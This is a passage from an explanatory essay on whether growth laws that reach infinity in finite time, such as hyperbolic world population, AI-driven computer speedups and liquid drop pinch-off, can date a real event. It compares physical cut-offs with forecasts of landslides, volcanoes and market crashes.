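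The two requirements are independent, so faster growth per round can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round lasts 1/n, there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. A singularity does occur if the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01, even if that round adds only 1/n to A. Any fixed minimum length for a round, however short, rules out a singularity.

Human generations don't shrink towards zero, which is a serious problem for the population singularity. On the hyperbola with t* = 2027, the annual growth rate is 1 divided by the years remaining, or 1 percent in 1927, 4 percent in 2002 and 10 percent in 2017. If mothers are 28 years old on average when their children are born, sustaining 1 percent growth takes about 2.6 surviving children per woman, 4 percent takes about six, and 10 percent takes about 33.

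The hyperbola could still fit well for centuries, because a delay of 28 years hardly matters when population takes 100 years to double. The approximation fails when the doubling time falls to about the length of a generation, which on this curve happens in the last quarter of the twentieth century. People chose smaller families before this biological limit took effect, but it would soon have kept population from following the curve anyway.

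### Solomonoff's doublings

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985 in which the generation time does shrink. In Ord's description, computers double in speed every two years because human engineers keep improving them. If AI programs take over the engineering, each doubling makes the programs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to 48 months.

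Both of Ord's conditions hold here, so mathematically there is a singularity in month 48. This requires that doublings can become arbitrarily short. But making a new generation of chips involves building equipment, running factories and testing the product, and some of that work takes time however fast the engineers think. Suppose, then, that no doubling can take less than one month.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Completed in month, without a floor | Completed in month, with a one-month floor |
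| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2× | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 4× | 36 | 36 |
| 3rd | 8× | 42 | 42 |
| 4th | 16× | 45 | 45 |
| 5th | 32× | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6th | 64× | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7th | 128× | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 8th | 256× | 47.81 | 49.5 |

The two histories are identical up to month 46.5. By month 48, computer speed has become infinite in one and has risen 64-fold in the other. From then on, speed in the second history grows exponentially, doubling every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. By month 60 the total increase is about 260,000-fold. A floor on the generation time removes the infinity, but the remaining growth could still be faster than anyone could cope with.

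Solomonoff's example also leaves out the increasing number of researchers and amount of capital that each successive doubling of chip performance has required. Faster programs supply only the researchers. Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking well before any singularity, because fast feedback loops, such as rewriting the software around a fixed AI model, soon run out of improvements unless slower loops continue too.

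### When ideas arrive at random

Solomonoff's model has doublings arrive at predictable times, but discoveries arrive irregularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works out how random waiting times affect a singularity date. In its model, each idea multiplies A by a fixed factor, and the average wait for the next idea shrinks as A grows. The numerical examples use an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a feedback strength B of 0.39, both taken from a working paper on automated AI research by Chan and colleagues. Li, Gao and colleagues stress that their results are illustrations, not forecasts.

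The explosion is certain if B is positive and impossible otherwise, and randomness doesn't change this. Without randomness, the explosion comes after 16.65 months. Adding randomness gives the date a distribution whose width depends on how lumpy progress is.

| Size of each idea | Mean date (months) | 90 percent range (months) | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Mean time left at detection (months) |
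| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

Good and bad luck average out over many small ideas but not over a few large ones, so with a few large ideas the explosion could come after seven months or after nearly five years.

Such a forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms as the date approaches, but Li and colleagues prove that its uncertainty stays the same as a fraction of the expected time remaining. For ideas that double A, the standard deviation is always 37 percent of that time, so it is about 7 months with 19 months to go and about 7 days with 19 days to go. The fraction stays constant because the future after any idea is a scaled-down copy of the future before it. The next wait is always expected to take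 about a quarter of the remaining time, but nobody can know its actual length in advance.

This result assumes that the forecaster already knows B and the other parameters. If B could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, because a barely positive B still guarantees an explosion but can delay it almost indefinitely. In one of the paper's illustrations, the median wait, given that an explosion happens, is about 17 months, but there is a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten years.

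The last two columns of the table show when an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. The test is as favourable to her as possible. She sees every idea arrive, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up progress if there were acceleration. To keep both kinds of error to 5 percent, she needs 130 ideas if they are small, and on average she has them with most of the time before the divergence remaining. If each idea doubles A, she needs nine, and by then fewer than two months remain on average. If she doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations is enough for every case, because the acceleration could be too weak to detect with that many.

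Finally, they added a delay, so that an idea helps research only some fixed time after its discovery. Any delay removes the singularity, which agrees with Ord's result. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so A grows super-exponentially but never becomes infinite. The proof applies only when all the feedback passes through the delay.

### What a good fit can establish

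The blow-up condition depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, but data cover only a finite range. World population has grown from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to about 8 billion today, which is about eleven doublings. The singularity depends on all the doublings after those. An analyst who stopped at month 46.5 in Solomonoff's example would have five doublings that fit a hyperbola perfectly, but could not tell from them whether the doubling time would eventually stop shrinking.

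With historical data, it is hard to identify the right curve even within the range of the record. Johansen and Sornette (2001) tried to fit a power law directly to their series in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and found many solutions whose errors differed by no more than a few percent. One fit to world population with the singularity date left free gave 2078 and an exponent of 1.9. Their headline date was 2052, and von Foerster's group had found an exponent of about 1. Other authors have used formulas with no singularity. Roodman mentions Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which also combines population and technology but has double-exponential solutions, and Robin Hanson's description of two million years of world output as a sum of ordinary exponentials.

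Such fits are evidence that growth accelerated and that, over the observed range, it rose with size in a particular way. Ord accepts such measurements as some evidence for a coming singularity, but considers this evidence limited because what happens at sizes not yet reached can always outweigh it.

The generation time is more informative because we can often estimate both it and its minimum long before the curve gets steep. Someone who believed every point on von Foerster's graph in 1960 could still have rejected the infinity, because people have to reach a certain age before they can have children. A milestone series gives us much less to work with, because Kremer's loop can't explain the milestones that predate human beings, and without a loop there is no generation time to estimate.

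## Judging the date as the limit of the model

People who build models with a singularity mostly accept the weakest of the four readings, that the law must fail by t*. Ord isn't sure that anyone who models AI research this way expects the infinity to happen. Li and colleagues, who borrow their parameters from Chan's group, report that the group also treats "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down.

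Reading the date as the limit of the model is more useful if we know how close to t* a law can get before it fails. Physicists have studied this in several systems that follow the same kind of law as population.

When physicists find an infinity in an equation, they usually conclude that the equation leaves something out. The missing effect is too weak to notice over most of the range but dominates at some small length or short time. For example, the equations for flowing liquids treat a liquid as continuous and ignore its molecules. This works for a bucket of water but fails for a thread three molecules wide. The smallest length or time at which a law still holds is called its cut-off, and a real system reaches the cut-off before any quantity becomes infinite.

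### How a liquid drop breaks

When a drop falls from a tap, a neck of liquid briefly connects it to the tap. Surface tension squeezes the neck with a pressure of roughly γ/h, where γ is the surface tension and h is the neck's radius. A thinner neck is under higher pressure, so it thins faster.

If viscosity is negligible, only the surface tension and the density ρ matter. The ratio γ/ρ has the unit of cubic metres per second squared, and there is only one way to combine it with the time left, t* − t, to get a length:

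h ≈ 0.7 (γ/ρ)^(1/3) (t* − t)^(2/3)

The exponent of 2/3 follows from the units alone, and the factor of about 0.7 comes from simulations. At t* the radius is zero, and the pressure and the speed of thinning are infinite. The physicist Jens Eggers showed in *Universal Pinching of 3D Axisymmetric Free-Surface Flow* (1993) that once viscosity matters, the exponent changes to 1, so the neck's radius h shrinks in direct proportion to t* − t. The reciprocal, 1/h, then follows the same hyperbola as the population curve.

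Putting the surface tension and density of mercury into the two-thirds law gives the following figures.

| Neck radius | Time left | Speed of thinning | Pressure (atmospheres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millimetre | 9 milliseconds | 7 cm per second | 0.005 |
| 1 micrometre | 0.3 microseconds | 2.3 m per second | 5 |
| 1 nanometre | 9 picoseconds | 74 m per second | 5,000 |

Burton, Rutledge and Taborek tested the two-thirds law on mercury in *Fluid Pinch-Off Dynamics at Nanometer Length Scales* (2004). They filmed the neck while it was wide enough to see, then tracked its electrical resistance, which rises as the neck narrows. The law held down to roughly nanometre scales, across about a millionfold range of neck sizes.

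It can't hold much further, because a mercury atom is about 0.3 nanometres across. Near that size the random motion of the molecules is as strong as the surface tension. In *Formation, Stability, and Breakup of Nanojets* (2000), Moseler and Landman simulated the individual molecules in jets of liquid propane a few nanometres wide, and found necks with a different shape from the one the continuous equations predict.

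The law therefore fails when about 9 picoseconds remain, which is about a billionth of the time that has passed since the neck was a millimetre wide. Viscosity may make it fail earlier, with about 100 picoseconds left. The pressure never becomes infinite, but the drop does break, almost exactly at t*.

Experimenters can also make the cut-off larger. Hennequin and colleagues did so in *Drop Formation by Thermal Fluctuations at an Ultralow Surface Tension* (2006), using a mixture whose surface tension is more than a million times lower than water's. Lowering the surface tension by this factor increases the scale at which random motion matters by the factor's square root, from a fraction of a nanometre to a fraction of a micrometre. The drops still broke, but random motion controlled the final stage, so the exact moment of breaking was partly a matter of chance.

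### How a spinning disc stops

A heavy metal disc spun on a smooth table wobbles lower and lower while its point of contact moves round the rim faster and faster. It makes a rising hum, then stops abruptly. Such a disc is sold as a toy called Euler's disk, and the Cambridge mathematician Keith Moffatt analysed its motion in *Euler's Disk and Its Finite-Time Singularity* (2000).

Let α be the angle between the disc and the table. The disc's energy is proportional to α. Moffatt assumed that the disc loses this energy to the thin layer of air it squeezes against the table, at a rate proportional to 1/α². The disc therefore sinks faster as it gets lower, and the solution is

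α ∝ (t* − t)^(1/3)

The contact point circles the rim at a rate proportional to 1/√α, which grows as (t* − t)^(−1/6) and becomes infinite at t*. For the toy, which weighs 400 grams and is 7.5 centimetres across, the formula gives about 100 seconds from an angle of 6 degrees to the end, roughly as long as it takes in practice.

As t* approaches, the law requires the disc to fall with ever greater acceleration. But only gravity pulls the disc down, so its acceleration can't exceed that of free fall. Moffatt estimated that the required acceleration passes this limit, and so the law must fail, on the order of a hundredth of a second before t*.

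The time left until the singularity therefore shrinks about 10,000-fold before the law fails, but the contact point speeds up less than fivefold because the exponent is only 1/6. A quantity with a singularity doesn't have to become enormous before other effects take over.

Other physicists disputed Moffatt's explanation of the energy loss. Van den Engh, Nelson and Roach reported in *Numismatic Gyrations* (2000) that removing the air made little difference to how long a coin or disc kept going, and attributed the loss to friction with the table. For *Speeding to a Stop* (2002), Easwar, Rouyer and Menon filmed a disc with a high-speed camera and measured an exponent closer to −1/3 than to Moffatt's −1/6. Rolling friction would produce −1/3, since it drains energy at a rate proportional to the speed of the contact point.

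This dispute hardly affects the date. Whichever mechanism dominates, the disc runs out of energy after a finite time, and an observer can predict when it will stop by fitting the right exponent to the motion, without knowing where the energy goes. The mechanism matters more for the cut-off, because Moffatt's estimate of when the law fails uses his own formula for the sinking disc.

### Phase transitions in small systems

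A magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. As the temperature approaches that value, the magnet's response to a weak magnetic field grows as an inverse power of the remaining difference and, according to the theory, becomes infinite. This happens because neighbouring atoms line up in patches, and the typical patch grows without limit.

In a finite magnet, no patch can be larger than the magnet, so the infinity becomes a rounded peak whose shape depends on L, the number of atoms across the magnet. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, the peak's width is proportional to 1/L and its height to L^(7/4). A grid 10 magnets across has a peak spread over about 10 percent of the critical temperature. A grid 1,000 across has a peak 100 times narrower and about 3,000 times higher.

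The top of the peak also shifts away from the true critical temperature, by an amount similar to the peak's width. A small grid therefore shows a gentle hump at the wrong temperature, while an ordinary piece of iron has so many atoms that its transition looks perfectly sharp. The size of the system limits how large patches can grow, which has the same effect as a cut-off. If that limit is too close to the scales on which the law holds, there is no distinct event to date.

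### Disagreement about general relativity

Physicists know that the equations for a liquid drop leave out molecules, but they don't know what, if anything, is missing from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory predicts that an astronaut who falls into a black hole with the mass of the Sun would reach infinite curvature at its centre within about 15 microseconds of crossing the horizon. Many physicists expect quantum effects to dominate near the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, but no experiment comes close to that scale.

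The philosophers of physics Karen Crowther and Sebastian De Haro describe four views of singularities in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities in the Search for a Theory of Quantum Gravity* (2022). Some physicists expect to remove singularities without a quantum theory of gravity. Others think that only such a theory can remove them. Some accept singularities as a legitimate part of physics, which a future theory might keep. And some are indifferent because singularities don't affect the questions they work on. Crowther and De Haro don't choose between these attitudes, but they point out that singularities are a reason to look for a quantum theory of gravity only if we expect that theory to remove them.

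So an infinity in an equation doesn't by itself prove that a cut-off exists. To show that, we need separate knowledge of what the system is made of. We have that knowledge for world population, so it is more like the drop than the black hole, but we don't have it for a milestone series.

### The claimed singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous medium. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalised sense, but mathematicians couldn't tell whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

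On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, found by an internal AI system, that a flow can break down. According to Duraiswami's *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the proof claims that for any viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a limited region of space and time, that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

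The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations all grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays finite and smooth.

The scaling shows how the speed can become infinite while the energy doesn't. If τ is the time left, the core's radius shrinks as τ^(1/2) and its length as τ^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows as τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 0.01. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, so it scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h). Each time τ shrinks a hundredfold, the speed goes up about tenfold and the core's energy falls to about a tenth.

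As of late November 2026, the claim is probably correct but has not gone through the normal process of acceptance. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the institute's evaluation "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

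Human mathematicians are still working through the argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrites part of it in readable form and calls it a major advance. The more cautious November preprint *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) still adds the condition "if its result is true". It rules out a type of singular flow that closely resembles OpenAI's, and concludes that any real singular flow must depend on a very delicate mechanism. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, summarising a BBC report, notes that people have not yet verified the fluid proof as confidently as a more recent AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

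The external force is essential to the September result. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol show in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) that a flow with the same general features stays regular if the force is analytic in space, a stricter condition than smoothness. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a singularity with no external force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) finds their general strategy clear but thinks it needs more work to become a properly written proof. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge and Buckmaster have not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

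Neither result would mean that water can move infinitely fast. OpenAI itself describes the singularity as a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid, after which one would have to track individual particles. Duraiswami estimates that real fluids would depart from the equations well before that. In a liquid, the pressure in the core falls until vapour bubbles form. In a gas, the flow becomes fast enough to compress the gas, but the equations are for incompressible fluids. In his computed vortex, the pressure drops by 0.34 to 0.61 times the density times the square of the peak swirling speed, so water at atmospheric pressure would form bubbles at around 13 to 17 metres per second. He did the work in four days with an AI system, so these numbers are provisional, but his conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values.

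Trefethen (2026), writing in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* just before the announcement, doubted that such singularities would ever occur in actual flows. The starting conditions would have to be very contrived, and small disturbances might stop the process. If someone proved that singularities can form, he thought the next challenge would be to understand why they matter so little in practice.

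### Comparing the cut-off with the range of the law

The drop and the disc suggest that we can judge a singularity date by dividing the time left before t* when the law reaches its cut-off by the whole time over which the law leads up to t*. If this ratio is tiny, t* is an accurate date for the end of the law, and any abrupt event that ends it will happen very close to t*. If the ratio is large, the event is spread out over time or doesn't happen at all.

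| System | Time from start to t* | Time left at the cut-off | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury drop, from a 1 mm neck | 9 milliseconds | 9 picoseconds | 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
| Euler's disk, from 6 degrees | 100 seconds | about 0.01 seconds | 1 to 10,000 |
| Solomonoff's computers, with a one-month floor | 48 months | 1.5 months | 1 to 32 |
| World population, from 1700 | 327 years | 40 to 55 years | about 1 to 7 |

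For population, the cut-off is the point where the doubling time falls to one human generation. This happens between about 1972 and 1987, depending on whether we calculate the doubling time from the current growth rate or from the actual length of the next doubling. Others have estimated the cut-off by fitting it to population data. Under either method, the curve is no reason to expect anything special in 2027 itself.

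Starting the history in 10,000 BC would make the ratio look much better, lowering it to about 1 to 250. But the date would still be uncertain by about half a century, because that uncertainty comes from the length of a human generation.

The ratio can also be misleading if we choose the wrong cut-off. The relevant cut-off is the first one the system reaches, which may not be the most obvious. A vortex in water can't shrink below molecular size, but bubbles form long before it gets that small. Likewise, people began having smaller families before population growth reached its biological limit. The law must therefore fail by the time a feedback process reaches its known limits, but it may well fail earlier.

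A small ratio also doesn't guarantee a dramatic event. Solomonoff's computers, for instance, just keep doubling every month. The drop breaks because a neck one molecule wide can't hold together, and we know that from studying liquids, not from the scaling law. Engineers who use similar laws to forecast fractures and landslides also already know what kind of event to expect.

The law also cannot describe what happens after t*, because the solution is undefined from then on. *Extreme flows* (2026) makes the same point about a similar equation. Putting 2028 into the population formula anyway gives a population of minus 180 billion.

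Whether anything else can fill this gap depends on the case. *Theory of Drop Formation* (Eggers, 1995) shows that the Navier–Stokes equations determine the motion uniquely after the drop breaks, if we restart them with two separate pieces of liquid. Trefethen explains that smooth flows of a compressible gas without viscosity do develop shock waves, but the equations then allow more than one continuation, and mathematicians have to add further conditions to pick out the right one. After t*, the spinning disc lies flat on the table. A growing population and a growing economy could likewise follow the same hyperbola before t* and then do completely different things.

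The date also doesn't limit how far the quantity can rise before the law fails. Ord points out that a hyperbola may stop fitting earlier than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level. It could successfully model a short period in which a quantity grows by many orders of magnitude.

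## Judging the date as a coming crisis or change of regime

Anyone who expects a crisis at t* needs evidence from outside the fitted law, usually an analogy. Before a hillside collapses or a stock-market bubble bursts, some measurable quantity often accelerates towards a finite-time singularity, and the collapse or crash comes near t*. If world history is accelerating in the same way, perhaps it is also approaching a crisis or change of regime.

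Sornette has studied such failures in materials, earthquakes and markets since the early 1990s. His 2001 paper with Johansen makes the fullest case for the crisis reading. They accept that singularities don't exist in nature, but think they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They date this transition to 2052, give or take ten years.

### How Johansen and Sornette arrived at 2052

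Johansen and Sornette used United Nations estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998, the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the same period, and six stock indices. The longest index was the Dow Jones, which the Foundation for the Study of Cycles had extended back from 1896 to 1790. They took logarithms of output and share prices so that only percentage changes would count. Every series grew faster than exponentially.

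A power law with a singularity fits all the series, but most are too short or noisy to yield a date. For world output and four of the indices, Johansen and Sornette fixed the singularity date t* in advance, mostly at 2040, 2050 and 2060, and fitted only the exponent. The good fits show that these series are compatible with a singularity in mid-century, but they aren't independent evidence for one. When Johansen and Sornette fitted the date as well, they got 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index, about a decade before the 2078 they found for population.

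To narrow the date down, they added log-periodic oscillations, which are ups and downs around the trend that quicken towards t*. The formula for population becomes

p = A + B(t* − t)^β + C(t* − t)^β cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)

The first two terms are the power law. The cosine completes a cycle each time the number of years left before the singularity shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω). For population, the fitted ω is about 6.3, so the factor is about 2.7. If one peak comes 500 years before the singularity, the next three come 185, 69 and 25 years before it. Cracking materials can behave like this because damage comes in bursts, separated by quiet periods that shorten as the material weakens.

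Adding oscillations to the population fit reduced its typical error by about three quarters, and the best fit put the singularity in 2056. A more elaborate formula for the Dow gave 2053. This agreement is the main evidence for a common date.

The similarity between the oscillations in population and in the Dow is weaker evidence of a coming change of regime than it appears. The population formula has seven adjustable numbers and is fitted to 18 data points, and its cosine term completes fewer than four cycles between the year 0 and 1998. The Dow formula has nine adjustable numbers. Five fits met Johansen and Sornette's requirements, with singularities in 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067, and the errors of the fits for 2046 and 2053 differ by about one part in 10,000. One requirement was that ω, which sets the frequency of the oscillations, had to be close to the values they had found before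 earlier market crashes. The similarity is therefore partly a result of how they selected the fits.

We can also check the Dow formula's predictions for recent years. It put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so it was falling further behind the predictions. At t*, the formula gives about 80 billion points. Johansen and Sornette advised taking such extrapolations with a "hand-full of salt".

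They also refitted the population formula to records that stop earlier.

| Last year of data | Fitted singularity date | Years still to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Adding 30 years of data moved the date 28 years later, so the singularity stayed about 60 years away. Johansen and Sornette treated the 1970 fit as a discrepancy. The other fits, including three that leave out the earliest points, range from 2043 to 2062, which gives 2052 ± 10. This margin is only the spread between overlapping versions of one record. It excludes the 1970 fit and all three dates they found from fits without oscillations.

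A note added just before publication cites Nottale, Chaline and Grou as independent support. They fitted a log-periodic law to 14 economic crises between the Neolithic and 1975 and got a date of 2080 ± 30 years. But their crises are milestones chosen by modern historians, so the recall objection applies to them too.

### The claim that the transition has already begun

World population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970, which seems to count against a singularity in 2052. Johansen and Sornette reply that friction and finite size always smooth out singularities in real systems, such as Euler's disk, so growth should slow some time before t*. The peak came about 80 years before t*, only 4 percent of the 2,000 years they studied. They conclude that humanity has probably already entered the transition.

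However, a ratio of 4 percent is much larger than the disc's 1 in 10,000, and it implies a gradual change rather than an abrupt one. The argument is also very hard to test, because it counts the slowdown in population growth as rounding-off but would have counted continued acceleration as an approach to the singularity. The data up to 2000 would look the same if population were levelling off with no crisis to follow.

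Johansen and Sornette's scenarios for the new regime cover almost every possibility, so they don't help to test the prediction either. In the worst, humanity enters a long recession as it destroys its environment, and a wealthy minority retreats behind fortifications. In a better one, clean energy and environmental treaties lead to a smooth transition towards a society that values knowledge over material wealth. People might also colonise other planets and start a new acceleration, with its own singularity centuries later.

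Sornette later retested the population trend with Hüsler in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (a 2011 preprint, published in a journal in 2014 under another title), comparing an exponential with a singular power law. They found that population grew super-exponentially until 1960 and more slowly than an exponential after that. In the decade before 2010 it grew at an almost constant rate of about 1 percent a year, which is exponential growth. The slower growth after 1960 is not what we would expect of a quantity still approaching a singularity.

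The carbon dioxide content of the atmosphere was growing at least exponentially, and most likely faster. Hüsler and Sornette therefore still expected a drastic change of regime, but they now based this on carbon dioxide rather than population. The carbon dioxide trend may not have lasted either, since Yakovenko's 2025 paper is about the end of hyperbolic growth in both population and carbon dioxide emissions.

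### Predicting when a slope will collapse

Cases with known outcomes make it easier to judge whether an accelerating signal can predict a crisis. Landslides are a good first case because engineers use almost the same plot for them as Yakovenko used for population.

As a slope creeps towards collapse, each new crack leaves less intact rock to hold the slope, so it moves faster. Near the end, the inverse of its velocity often falls in a straight line towards zero. The failure forecast method extends this line and takes the point where it crosses zero as the time of collapse. *Displacement of a landslide retaining wall* traces the theory behind the method to Saito, Fukuzono and Voight.

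Suppose a slope moves 5 millimetres a day at the start and 10 millimetres a day on day 20. Its inverse velocity has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 days per millimetre, so a straight line through those values reaches zero on day 40. If the instrument reads 9 millimetres on day 20 instead of 10, the line reaches zero on day 45, and anyone relying on it would expect five more days than they have. If the day 20 reading is correct but a reading on day 30 is 10 percent too low, the line through those two reaches zero on day 42.5. Later forecasts are more accurate, provided that someone keeps measuring.

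The law often holds well. A hillside at Mud Creek in California collapsed in 2017, and *Multi-sensor remote sensing captures geometry and slow-to-fast sliding transition* reconstructs its movement from satellite images. The fitted exponent was 1.02, with an 89 percent range of 0.91 to 1.12, so the velocity followed almost the same simple hyperbola as world population. But the fit used the actual date of collapse, so it doesn't show how accurate a forecast would have been.

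Good forecasts of failure tend to come late. *Random forest forecasting of time to failure for Granite hydraulic fracturing* describes 14 laboratory experiments that used the sounds of cracking granite instead of velocity. The inverse of their rate was too noisy to use until about 40 seconds before failure. The useful period can be longer for real slopes. *Perspectives on the prediction of catastrophic slope failures from satellite InSAR* found acceleration in the weeks before three past collapses, one of them at an open-pit mine. *Towards prospective failure time forecasting of slope failures* (Leinauer, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that forecasts are typically unstable and diverge at first, then converge as the collapse approaches.

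Many accelerations end without a collapse. Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, contrast two cases. At Preonzo in Switzerland, a warning system based on a velocity threshold allowed people to evacuate in time. At Veslemannen in Norway, the slope repeatedly sped up and slowed down before it failed, and simple methods gave frequent false alarms. *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024) distinguishes an early regime, in which a slope moves intermittently and nobody can predict a catastrophe, from a final regime, in which prediction is possible.

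Lei and Sornette think log-periodic oscillations can make use of these stops and starts. They assembled 109 landslides, rockbursts, glacier break-offs and eruptions from the past century, and report in *LPPLS*, a summary of the study, that a power law with the oscillations describes the events much better than a plain one. All 109 events ended in failure, so the sample can show how well the formula fits before a disaster, but not how often the same pattern appears when no disaster follows. Lei and Sornette left real forecasting to future work.

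In their 2026 warning system, the fitted log-periodic singularity date is only supporting evidence. It can't raise the warning level by itself, because it is more sensitive to noise and to the fitting procedure than the movement signals are. The level rises mainly when fast movements become more common, and then when extremely fast ones appear that don't fit the slope's usual pattern. In an earlier test on three past rockslides, looking for such outliers gave far fewer false alarms than a velocity threshold (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2023, *Dragon-king detection for real-time forecast of catastrophic rock slope failures*).

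They also treat scattered and drifting dates as a sign that there is no clear singularity. By that standard, the population date that moved from 2034 to 2062 would not be a usable forecast.

### Volcanoes and forecasts made in advance

The record for volcanoes depends even more on hindsight. In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025), Lei, Sornette and colleagues say they had previously applied their model only to past eruptions. They are now testing it on an underwater volcano off Oregon that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. By 8 November 2026 they had issued 12 sealed forecasts, which they plan to reveal after the next eruption, or at a later date if the forecasts prove wrong.

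The same volcano shows why one successful forecast isn't enough to trust a method. About seven months before it erupted in 2015, researchers forecast an eruption within a one-year window, based on how the sea floor swells as magma collects. When they used the technique again, the rate of swelling varied too much for reliable forecasts.

### Predicting when a market will crash

Sornette explains bubbles by imitation. Rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further, so the growth rate increases. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that the theory links this acceleration to a rising risk of a crash, not to a crash at the fixed date t*. The bubble may also end by levelling off gently, which makes it harder to say when a forecast has failed.

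Sornette's group at ETH Zurich registered forecasts in advance to avoid the biases of hindsight. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009), they published a digital fingerprint of each forecast and revealed the text months later, so they could not change a forecast or hide a failure. The first round contained four forecasts, each with a time window that had a 60 percent chance of including the end of the bubble.

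| Asset | 60 percent window | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stalled around the window, and an 11 percent fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed one or two months before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13 percent fall began within the window |
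| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12 percent fall, then a strong recovery |

The group counted its predictions for Brazilian shares and gold as successes, but it hadn't defined success beforehand. Its wider, 90 percent window for gold lasted almost 11 months, so the prediction would have been hard to get wrong. The fall in gold also didn't end the boom, since by 2011 the price had risen more than 50 percent above its 2009 peak.

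The third round, in November 2010, was much larger. In the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25 of them. They later scored the forecasts by a method they called "somewhat subjective", giving at least 15 of the 25 the top mark for timing and at least three the lowest. However, about 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last data used. One dip across many markets could account for most of the hits, so the 25 forecasts amount to far fewer than 25 independent tests.

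Other researchers have had mixed results. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) mentions two predictions published before the expected crash date, one right and one wrong. *On the nature of the stock market* describes an attempt to forecast crashes by refitting the formula every day, which gave "too many false positives" and only a limited advantage. In *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021), the error in t* shrank only slightly as the transition approached, and the change wasn't statistically significant. This is a worrying difference from landslides, for which forecasts usually improve in the last weeks or days.

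### Why the successes don't transfer to world history

Log-periodic forecasting has probably had its most practical success in rocket engineering. Sornette's group discovered log-periodic oscillations in the sounds made by pressure tanks for the European Ariane rocket, as he recounts in *Predictability of catastrophic events*. According to *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, engineers now use a patented version of the method as a standard test of these tanks.

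The tanks are almost ideal for this purpose. Engineers can test many similar ones to learn which signals come before a failure. The tanks also fail by one well-understood mechanism, the growth of cracks, and sensors can record every burst of cracking as the pressure rises.

Slopes are harder because their geology differs, but researchers can compare dozens of collapses and measure each slope daily until it collapses. Markets provide plenty of data, but bubbles differ and often deflate at the same time, and traders may react to the forecasts. Sornette's group decided not to target the largest crashes, which come once or twice a decade, because collecting enough of them would take longer than an academic career.

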